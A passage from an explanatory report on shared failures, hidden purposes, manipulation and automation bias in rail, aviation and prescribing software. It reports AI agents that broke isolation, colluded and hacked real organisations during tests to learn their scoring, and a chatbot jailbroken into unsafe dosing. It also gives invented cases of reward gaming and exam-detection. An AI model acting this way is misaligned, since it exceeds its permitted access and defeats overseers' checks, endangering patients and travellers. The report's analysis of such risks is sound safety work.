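The system removed a plan from the queue only after processing it, so the plan that caused the failure stayed at the front and stopped the software again each time engineers reconnected it. NATS, the air traffic control provider, did not contact Frequentis for more than four hours. Frequentis estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted.

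### The cost of a safe stop

During the failure, NATS staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handled about 800 in a busy hour. NATS restricted departures to match the slower rate, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. However, it disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 who had their flights cancelled. The total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million.

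NATS argues that stopping was the safest response because the software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one flight plan or many. The panel thinks the system should have set the suspect plan aside and carried on.

New test results that NATS submitted in July 2024 strengthened the panel's position. They showed that the original 2018 software would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and continued with the rest. Frequentis had rewritten much of the software in 2021 and left out the check that made this possible. NATS had not known the check existed. The CAA had not audited the rewrite because it considered a significant safety risk unlikely.

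NATS's concern about many faulty plans is still reasonable, but the software doesn't have to stop completely after the first one. It could set aside one or two and stop only if more failed soon afterwards.

### One software version on thousands of aircraft

A common-cause failure can also affect a whole fleet. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising from Cancun to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings as reported in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

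BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the aircraft's drop probably happened during a switchover between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which operate surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds.

Airbus identified a weakness in one type of ELAC when it runs software version L104. It told airlines to replace the affected units with ones running L103+, an earlier version, according to a summary of its notice in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Airbus said in a statement published by AirInsight that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Particles from space can do this by changing a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a memory chip.

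About 6,000 aircraft may have had the weakness. Kammel and Philip (2025) report in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* that most needed only a simple update from the cockpit, but about 1,000 older ones needed separate treatment. European and American regulators issued emergency directives at the end of November. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported soon afterwards that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

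The cause of the JetBlue incident is uncertain, despite the size of the recall. In Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, researchers said it was still unclear whether the Sun was responsible. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, May 2026) still described the role of the software update as a suspicion.

The recall was still sensible, because airlines could return to an earlier software version and the possible harm was severe. A second ELAC protects well against a random fault in the first, but a burst of radiation could affect both, on many aircraft, within the same few hours.

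### A wrong risk score in 2,600 practices

Common-cause failures in prescribing can go unnoticed for much longer than those in rail or aviation, because patients don't all fall ill on the same day. In 2016, English doctors learned that some of their patients' heart-risk scores had been wrong since as early as 2009.

The scores came from QRISK2, the predecessor of the QRISK3 calculator. SystmOne, a medical records program from TPP, filled in the calculator automatically from each patient's record. But the calculator and the records used different codes for the same diagnoses, so TPP needed a table to translate between them. Some codes were missing from the table, and others were translated incorrectly.

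In a letter from NHS England to general practices, *In full*, Geddes explains that doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves avoided the error. The online version was also correct. But a doctor who doubted a score and just ran the built-in calculator again would have got the same wrong answer.

Suppose the translation table left out a patient's rheumatoid arthritis, which raises the risk of heart disease. Her score might be 9% instead of 11%, below the 10% cut-off in force since 2014. Her doctor would have no reason to offer a statin or to suspect that the score was wrong.

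Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's final estimate that 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, may have had wrong scores. Far fewer had the wrong treatment. TPP said that most errors were small and that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold. The medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to be low. It remains unclear how many patients took a statin unnecessarily or went without one they needed.

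Even a correct recalculation couldn't always settle what a patient should do. NHS England asked practices to review people who were taking statins but whose new score was below 10%. The statin had lowered their cholesterol and therefore their score, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without it. Geddes's letter suggests these patients could either stay on the statin or try stopping it and have their risk checked every year.

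### Models that make the same mistakes

If many clinics used the same language model, a single fault could affect them all, as happened with QRISK2. The fault would be harder to find, because a language model has no translation table to check line by line. Doctors usually make different mistakes from one another, so a pharmacist who sees prescriptions from 20 doctors may notice that one is prescribing oddly. If all 20 followed the same model, its mistakes would be harder to notice because no doctor's prescriptions would differ from the rest.

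An obvious solution is to have a second company's model check the first. Recent measurements suggest that this helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

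These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. A more useful figure for safety would also reflect how often they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all cases where at least one model is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

With invented error rates, suppose two models each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 prescriptions, and each mistake has three possible forms.

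| | Independent errors | Half the errors on the same patients |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 2.5 | 25 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.8 | 15 |
| Share of cases with any error | 0.9% | 20% |

The last column uses the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found. A system that escalated cases only when the models disagreed would miss about 15 mistakes instead of one.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily fix a shared fault. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

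*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasters' predictions, if their errors are equally large, reduces the typical error by about 32% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only about 8% at 0.77.

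None of these studies measured prescribing, and exam questions may exaggerate how much models' errors overlap. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same mistake. This could partly explain why more accurate models have more similar errors. Still, the studies covered quite different tasks and all found heavy overlap, so it would be unwise to assume that two medical models fail independently.

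Shared errors can also distort testing. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked answers as correct when they contained mistakes it also made. A company that used one language model to grade another's prescriptions could get a misleadingly good result for the same reason.

### Different designs

One defence is to have a second team write different software for the backup. This might well have prevented the 2023 flight-plan failure, because NATS's specification covered duplicate waypoint names and the supplier missed that requirement in the code. A second team would have been less likely to help on the Cambrian line, because both teams would have worked from the same incomplete specification.

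Different software for a backup is also expensive to develop, connect and assess. NATS uses it for radio and radar but not for flight plans, and told the CAA panel that it knew of no other air traffic control provider that used it for flight plans.

A check that works differently from the main system is often cheaper than a backup that does, because the check can be much simpler than the system. RAIB says that monitoring the part of the program that stopped would have prevented the loss of speed limits. In England, regularly comparing a few hundred SystmOne scores with those from the online calculator might have revealed the QRISK2 error years earlier.

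Written limits like Utah's give a learned model a check that is unlikely to share its mistakes. For example, a pharmacist's list of maximum doses can serve as a check on a language model.

### Staged updates

Another defence is to install new software in a few places first and wait before installing it everywhere. If a fault appears, fewer people are at risk and the old version is still available. This works well for faults that show up quickly, but those described here took years to appear. The Cambrian system had been in full service for more than six years when its fault appeared, and the rewritten flight-plan software for about two.

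Suppose an update causes a dangerous event once in 10 million flight hours, and an airline first tries it on 100 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. The trial would take an average of 27 years to produce one event, so a trial of a few weeks would almost certainly miss the problem. With the update on 6,000 aircraft, the first event would come after an average of about five and a half months.

Updates also can't be rolled out in stages when a system has only one installation, as with the UK's flight-plan software. The best alternative is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs, including deliberately awkward ones. In 2021, this could have shown that the new version stopped on a plan that the old one passed to staff, but only if somebody had thought to include such a plan.

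When a repair is urgent, however, a slow rollout leaves people exposed to a known fault. Airbus had an advantage because it could send airlines back to an earlier software version instead of putting a new one on thousands of aircraft.

A prescribing service that builds on another company's language model may have less control over its decisions, because a change to the model can alter them even if the service's own code stays the same. The service can insist on a fixed version and test each replacement before switching. After a switch, a regulator would also have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still counts. If Utah's physicians reviewed 250 renewals from one version of a model and the company then replaced it, those reviews would be much weaker evidence about the renewals that followed.

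## Hidden purposes, manipulation and deception

Software can also harm the people who depend on it because its maker deliberately built it to serve the maker's own interests, or because an outsider manipulated it. A learned system might also learn to mislead people, without anyone intending it, if doing so raised its score in training. An American software company has admitted building a hidden interest into a prescribing system, and a Polish train maker denies doing so in its trains. Outsiders have manipulated both railway equipment and a medical chatbot. Misconduct by the AI system itself has so far been found only in general-purpose agents, outside these three fields.

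### An opioid company pays for an alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its medical records software for free and earned money partly by charging drug companies for creating alerts in it. One client sold extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that act over many hours. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in an agreement with prosecutors, describes how the two companies designed an alert to increase sales of these drugs. The document does not name the client, but Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*.

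The companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it. By 2015 the client was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses as the public learned about the dangers. A Practice Fusion sales manager estimated that an alert about pain would bring the client 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. He told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

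In March 2016 the client agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for the alert and the rest for an analysis of past records. Under the contract, the project was to follow national guidelines and was not to encourage doctors to prescribe the client's products.

The result was a rule-based system with three prompts:

1. Record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient has scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or has a diagnosis of chronic pain, go through a longer questionnaire about the pain.
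3. If the pain has persisted, choose a follow-up plan from a menu.

Each prompt looks like ordinary good care, but the menu was a problem because it presented opioids, including extended-release ones, as equal alternatives to physical therapy and acetaminophen, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids and to reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain. Staff at both companies read this guideline while designing the alert and left its advice out.

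The alert ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, so the client paid roughly 0.4 cents per alert. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told the client that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also presented figures in which these drugs did worst of the treatments it compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain. Patients on strong opioids may have been in worse condition to begin with, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well, but it gave no reason to promote them. One of the client's lawyers considered pausing the program, but it continued.

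Practice Fusion admitted that the alert led to additional prescriptions, and that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. The size of the effect is uncertain because the alerts went to doctors whose patients were in pain, and those doctors would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, this consists of more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also cover alleged kickbacks for 13 other alerts and claims that the company obtained certification for its software dishonestly. The company has not admitted those allegations.

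The alert only gave advice, and none of its components malfunctioned. Testing the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the specification itself served the client. A doctor couldn't have detected the bias from a single alert either. Someone could have found it by comparing the menu with the new guideline, or by asking who had paid for the alert and helped to write it. The agreement with prosecutors now requires an independent body to approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it.

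A similar bias in a learned model would be harder to find. A company could favour a sponsor's drug through its choice of training examples, leaving no menu for investigators to read. They would have to compare the model's recommendations across many patients, or find emails discussing the scheme.

### The trains that would not start

In 2021 Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, needed a major overhaul of 11 Impuls trains. It chose an independent workshop, SPS, over the manufacturer, Newag, which had also bid. After the overhaul the trains would not start, and SPS could not find out why. It hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' computers and reported that somebody had programmed it to lock the trains.

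Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes several locking conditions that the researchers found. Some trains locked after standing still for 21 days, and some locked when GPS placed them on the grounds of an independent workshop. One train locked itself on 21 November and 21 December every year and unlocked itself at the start of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. The researchers examined 30 trains and found only six without hidden locks, according to Bankier.pl's *Śledczy w siedzibie Newagu. Awarie Impulsów pod lupą prokuratury*.

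The trains broke down during maintenance, not while they were running, so passengers faced disrupted timetables but were not in direct danger. Fail-safe design does not protect against this kind of interference, because a train that cannot move counts as safe.

Newag denies the accusation. In its 2025 white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), the company states that it has never introduced anything to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without a licence for the control software, and accuses the researchers of endangering passengers by tampering with that software.

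The argument about motive is not very strong, since overhauls of such trains are worth hundreds of millions of złoty a year, according to TVN24's *Newag kontra hakerzy. Zarzucili spółce celowe wyłączanie pociągów, teraz dostali pozew*. Newag has also suggested that the researchers or a competitor could have altered the software. But SPS hired the researchers because the trains were already stuck, so it is hard to see how they could have caused the original problem. Newag itself states in its lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. They changed only stored settings, because new software would have needed fresh certification, and they left at least one train unrepaired for that reason.

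Woźniak sides with the researchers and says Poland's national computer emergency team found their conclusions credible. Even if the researchers are right about what the code does, that doesn't prove who wrote or ordered it.

By February 2024, prosecutors in Kraków had taken over two criminal investigations. Bankier.pl describes Newag as the suspect in one and the possible victim in the other, which began when Newag complained of hacking. Prokuratura Krajowa (2024), the national prosecutor's office, confirmed that Kraków was investigating whether somebody had misled the users of several dozen trains. Newag has also brought two civil suits against SPS and members of Dragon Sector. It is seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów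 pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) described the dispute as open in March 2026, and no court seems to have ruled on who put the locks there.

If Newag wins its copyright claim, other workshops may be afraid to look for similar locks. The researchers found these ones only by reading code that Newag says they had no right to read. The EU's highest court has held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag replies that neither the railway nor SPS held a licence, and that changing a stored setting isn't a repair.

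### False commands and unsafe text

On 27 August 2023, two men in north-eastern Poland broadcast the radio signal that triggers trains' emergency brakes. According to TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary*, prosecutors counted 18 passenger and freight trains that stopped or could have stopped. The trial court found no serious material damage. An appeal court later sentenced one man to a year in prison and fined the other 16,000 złoty.

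The system obeyed a false command, but the command could only stop trains. A chatbot that gives medical advice has no such built-in fail-safe, because it can recommend too much of a drug as easily as too little.

In January 2026 Mindgard, a London company that sells AI security testing, got Doctronic's public chatbot to state three times the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin. It also got the chatbot to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy called the company's systems some of the easiest he had ever broken. Mindgard says it reported the problem twice that month, and that Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket both times. Mindgard benefits from alarming results, but Doctronic did not dispute that its chatbot could produce such text.

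Doctronic says the text can't become a prescription. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that the Utah program is structured differently from the chatbot Mindgard tested. The program checks doses against outside databases, and nothing in a conversation can change the code that limits it to renewing listed drugs at their existing dose. The company excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin from all its programs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says "hard stops" prevent the pilot from dispensing them.

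This is a good answer to the OxyContin example, provided the system works as Pavelle describes. A drug list in separate code still applies when somebody manipulates the chatbot, whereas a list given to the chatbot only as an instruction might not. But outsiders have to take the company's word for the design. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Utah's independent evaluation could settle the question by testing the real program.

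The notes that clinicians read could still lead to harm. Axios reports that a malicious user could influence medical summaries as well as refill recommendations. For example, a patient might get the chatbot to write that a recent kidney test was normal when no such test was done. A physician who reads the summary but not the whole conversation may then approve a renewal that should have waited.

Patients can lie to doctors too, so manipulation adds only part of this risk. The added risk is a false statement in neutral clinical language, with no sign that the patient was its only source. In Utah, the worst likely result is an unsuitable renewal of a medicine the patient already takes. A misleading note could do more harm in Doctronic's telehealth clinic, which operates in all 50 states, because physicians there can presumably start new medicines.

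The company has a second AI layer, called "guardian", which monitors conversations for risky behaviour. This may catch some attempts at manipulation, but if the second layer uses a similar language model, the same attempt could work on both. A more reliable safeguard would probably be to show the physician where each statement came from, and to take pharmacy records and laboratory results directly from their source. The physician would still have to read this information, and clinicians often accept what software shows them. Under the pilot's planned third phase, no physician would read most of the renewals.

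### General-purpose agents that broke their limits

The hidden purposes at Practice Fusion belonged to people. A learned system could also mislead people through specification gaming if its training rewarded outputs that created a false impression. It could do this without having feelings or understanding what a lie is.

The clearest recent evidence concerns AI agents, language models that can run programs and carry out long computer tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find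 out how the test's scoring worked.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

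These agents could write and run code, and the two break-ins happened during tests of hacking skills, so these cases are poor evidence of how often a prescribing chatbot would misbehave. They do show that capable models sometimes go beyond what their developers allowed, and that isolation can fail if nobody checks it.

No comparable case seems to be publicly known in rail, aviation or prescribing. That is only mildly reassuring, because few learned systems have had real authority in these fields, and a system that misled its reviewers would appear to be working well.

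### Three hypothetical cases

The following cases and all their numbers are invented. None of them requires a system to form a secret plan.

In a hypothetical prescribing system, developers train an agent to earn one point for every prescription renewal it completes without escalation. Of 1,000 patients on a blood thinner, 50 have had unusual bleeding and would say so if asked directly, which would give the agent a score of 950. If the agent instead asks only whether everything is going well with the tablets, ten of them mention the bleeding and the score rises to 990. The other 40 get another supply, and a physician who reviews their conversations sees nothing wrong.

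**Rail (hypothetical).** A learned dispatching assistant earns a point whenever a dispatcher accepts one of its suggestions. Dispatchers accept 60% of its weaker suggestions in quiet periods but 90% when they are busy. The assistant learns to hold back weaker suggestions until the dispatcher is too busy to examine them. The interlocking limits the harm to delays. The assistant would be more dangerous if the railway also let it authorise trains to pass a faulty signal.

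**Aviation (hypothetical).** Developers reward an air traffic control agent for short routes, but penalize it heavily if an examiner sees it leave too little margin between aircraft. The exam exercises always last half an hour and begin with a similar number of aircraft. The agent learns to leave wide margins in traffic that looks like an exam, so it passes, but it leaves narrow margins in service.

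| Case | Ability it would need | Access it would need | What would block it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal agent avoids awkward questions | Choosing wording that draws out fewer problems | Freedom to decide what to ask, and a reward for avoiding escalation | Required questions, if separate code enforces them; monitoring of the escalation rate |
| Dispatching assistant waits for busy periods | Predicting when people will accept a suggestion | Control over timing, and data that reflect the dispatcher's workload | The interlocking; Deutsche Bahn's present assistant uses an optimiser that earns nothing for acceptance |
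| Air traffic agent recognises its exam | Telling exam traffic from ordinary traffic | Authority to instruct aircraft | Human controllers still give the instructions; collision-avoidance equipment is a last resort |

The first row omits physician review because it does little to catch questions that the agent never asked. A falling escalation rate would be a better warning. If Utah's rate fell from 28% to 5% while the patients and drugs stayed similar, the drop would deserve investigation even if physicians agreed with every renewal.

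A live shadow trial, like the one Project Bluebird is aiming for, would help with the third case because the traffic would no longer look like a test. But unlike the simulated aircraft in training, the real ones wouldn't obey the agent, so a sufficiently capable agent could learn to tell the difference.

### Do these systems have the means?

Sceptics can fairly say that most of the systems in this field are too simple to have hidden purposes or to manipulate or deceive anyone. Each of the prototype ACAS Xu networks takes in five numbers and scores five possible turn advisories. It can't write a misleading note or detect from its input whether it is being tested. It can still give dangerous advice, but only by mistake, and researchers can look for such mistakes mathematically. A track circuit or the MCAS control law is even less capable of having a purpose of its own. For such systems, it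 makes much more sense to worry about faulty sensors, wrong specifications and their builders' interests.

Companies have begun to put general-purpose models into similar roles. Doctronic's chatbot talks to patients, and the OpenAI model in the Nairobi clinics reads consultations as they happen. These models can adapt their wording to the listener, and their training text includes a lot about exams, audits and safety tests. No language model is known to control trains or aircraft, but one could influence them indirectly, for example by helping to write the control software or its tests.

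A model's general ability matters less here than what the company connects it to and rewards it for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could run code, while a renewal chatbot that can only exchange text with a patient and fill in a form has far fewer ways to exceed its limits. But the first hypothetical case requires only a conversation and a badly chosen reward. Regulators could ask every company in such a pilot what its model was rewarded for in training, and whether any of that reward depended on avoiding human review.

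## The human who is meant to catch the error

Designers and regulators often rely on a person to catch software's mistakes. Boeing relied on pilots, the Cambrian line's supplier on signallers, and Utah on physicians.

To stop an error, this supervisor has to do four things in order:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Understand what it is.
3. Decide what to do.
4. Act in time.

A supervisor who completed each of four steps correctly 90% of the time would stop only about 66% of errors, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

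The prescribing alerts, autopilot and collision-avoidance equipment in this section follow written rules. The experiments on automation bias involve either learned models or advice that researchers presented as coming from one.

### Why doctors dismiss most alerts

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) covers 342,338 allergy warnings for opioids at two hospitals in Boston. The override rate there rose over ten years and reached 89.7% in 2013.

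Many overrides are sensible. In Medina, the most common reasons were that the physician would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%), so the warning may still have helped. In Boston, 38% of the recorded reactions were side effects such as an upset stomach rather than true allergies.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary-care practices that had screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Prescribers still overrode 60% of the 24,849 that remained. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The share of inappropriate overrides is probably lower among other prescribers, but even a much lower share would matter across thousands of alerts.

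Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings. Suppose a doctor gets 50 alerts a day that look much alike, and one of them matters. If she dismisses all 50 without reading them, she is right 98% of the time and saves several minutes.

### How a teenager received 39 times his dose

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a colonoscopy. He was due to take one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening, but he took about 39. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

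**The unit.** Children who weigh less than 40 kg normally get doses based on their weight, as AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* explains. The boy weighed 38.6 kg, so the doctor had to order in milligrams per kilogram. She entered 5 mg/kg, which came to 193 mg. The tablets contained 160 mg, and a pharmacist asked her to change the order to match. She typed "160", but the unit was still set to mg/kg. The software calculated

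160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

and rounded this to 38.5 tablets.

The doctor dismissed an overdose warning on her screen. The pharmacist dismissed one too, probably because he saw the 160 he expected. According to Wachter, the hospital's pharmacists were getting alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month.

A dispensing robot packed the tablets exactly as ordered. A person counting out 38 tablets for one dose would probably have stopped to ask, but the robot had no rule about unusual quantities.

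The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose looked large, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The scan confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.

Staff discovered the error only after the patient complained of anxiety, confusion and numbness, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He had a seizure but survived.

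The barcode scan could catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it checked the tablets against the order, which was itself wrong. Levitt had noticed the problem, but the scan looked like an independent check, so she dismissed her concern. The Hospitalist attributes the staff's decisions to their trust in the electronic record.

A hard limit would have been much more reliable here than another warning. Hard limits can delay necessary treatment, as the warfarin block in Philadelphia did, but hardly anyone needs ten times the usual dose of Septra. A block at that level would have stopped this order while almost never blocking a necessary one.

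### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA's final report, the accident probably began when ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes outside the aircraft that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in charge.

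| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The speed on the left display drops from about 275 to 60 knots. One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is climbing and slowing down. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot applies full power and keeps pulling the nose up. |
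| 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops. |
| About 130 | The pilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the water. |

The crew noticed the lost airspeed within 11 seconds, but BEA found that they did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed and never recognised the stall. The procedure is to hold a nose angle and engine power that pilots know to be safe until the readings return. The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, so leaving the controls almost alone would probably have been enough.

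The software made the stall harder to recognise. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the flight-control computers switched to simpler rules that no longer prevented a stall. The computers also rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was very low, which silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who trusted the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

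Other crews had lost airspeed data on the same family of aircraft and landed safely. But the BEA found that the two copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. In 2013 the FAA issued a rule requiring US airlines to train pilots by 2019 to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

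A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet before they collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002. Both had TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment. The pilots noticed the danger almost a minute before the collision but had difficulty deciding which instruction to follow.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, allows a countdown to the collision:

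- **50 seconds before.** TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic.
- **43 seconds.** The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- **36 seconds.** TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew follows the advisory. In the Tupolev, a copilot points out that TCAS wants a climb, but the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down.
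- **29 seconds.** The controller repeats his instruction. He also tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is to its right, when it is to its left.
- **13 seconds.** The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller.
- **8 seconds.** TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. It is still descending.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew had begun to follow the controller's instruction just as the TCAS advisory arrived, so obeying TCAS would have meant reversing their manoeuvre. The controller did not know about the advisories, because TCAS didn't send them to him. He was working alone while a colleague rested, which his employer had tolerated at night for years.

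BFU also blamed the rules, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the TCAS pilot's guide called the equipment a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. The same problem had arisen in 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided. Less than two weeks after Überlingen, Japan's investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to settle whether TCAS or the controller takes priority.

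ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to give a resolution advisory precedence over a controller's instruction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions to climb or descend.

Engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse its advisories if one crew did the opposite, but only when the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in altitude. At Überlingen the two aircraft descended at nearly the same altitude, so TCAS never reversed its advisories. Version 7.1 fixed this, and European rules required it on existing airliners by December 2015. Airbus went further and offered an autopilot function that flies the advisory unless the pilot intervenes.

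The new rule largely takes the decision away from the pilots. That seems right for collision avoidance, because TCAS has more recent altitude data than the controller and coordinates with the other aircraft, and nobody has time to check its advice. In medicine, the supervisor usually does have time to check, and following the machine's advice can be a mistake.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

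The clearest measurement of commission errors slightly predates the current language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups and gave each physician six written cases with recommendations from a language model. One group saw correct recommendations, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed training in using AI and were free to ignore the recommendations.

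In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated hospital patients on paper, with and without a model's predictions.

| Participants | Compared with | Correct in the comparison | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | Correct advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
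| Dratsch: very experienced | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Qazi: physicians | A group that saw no errors | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| *Selective Prediction*: clinicians | No AI | 66% | 56% |

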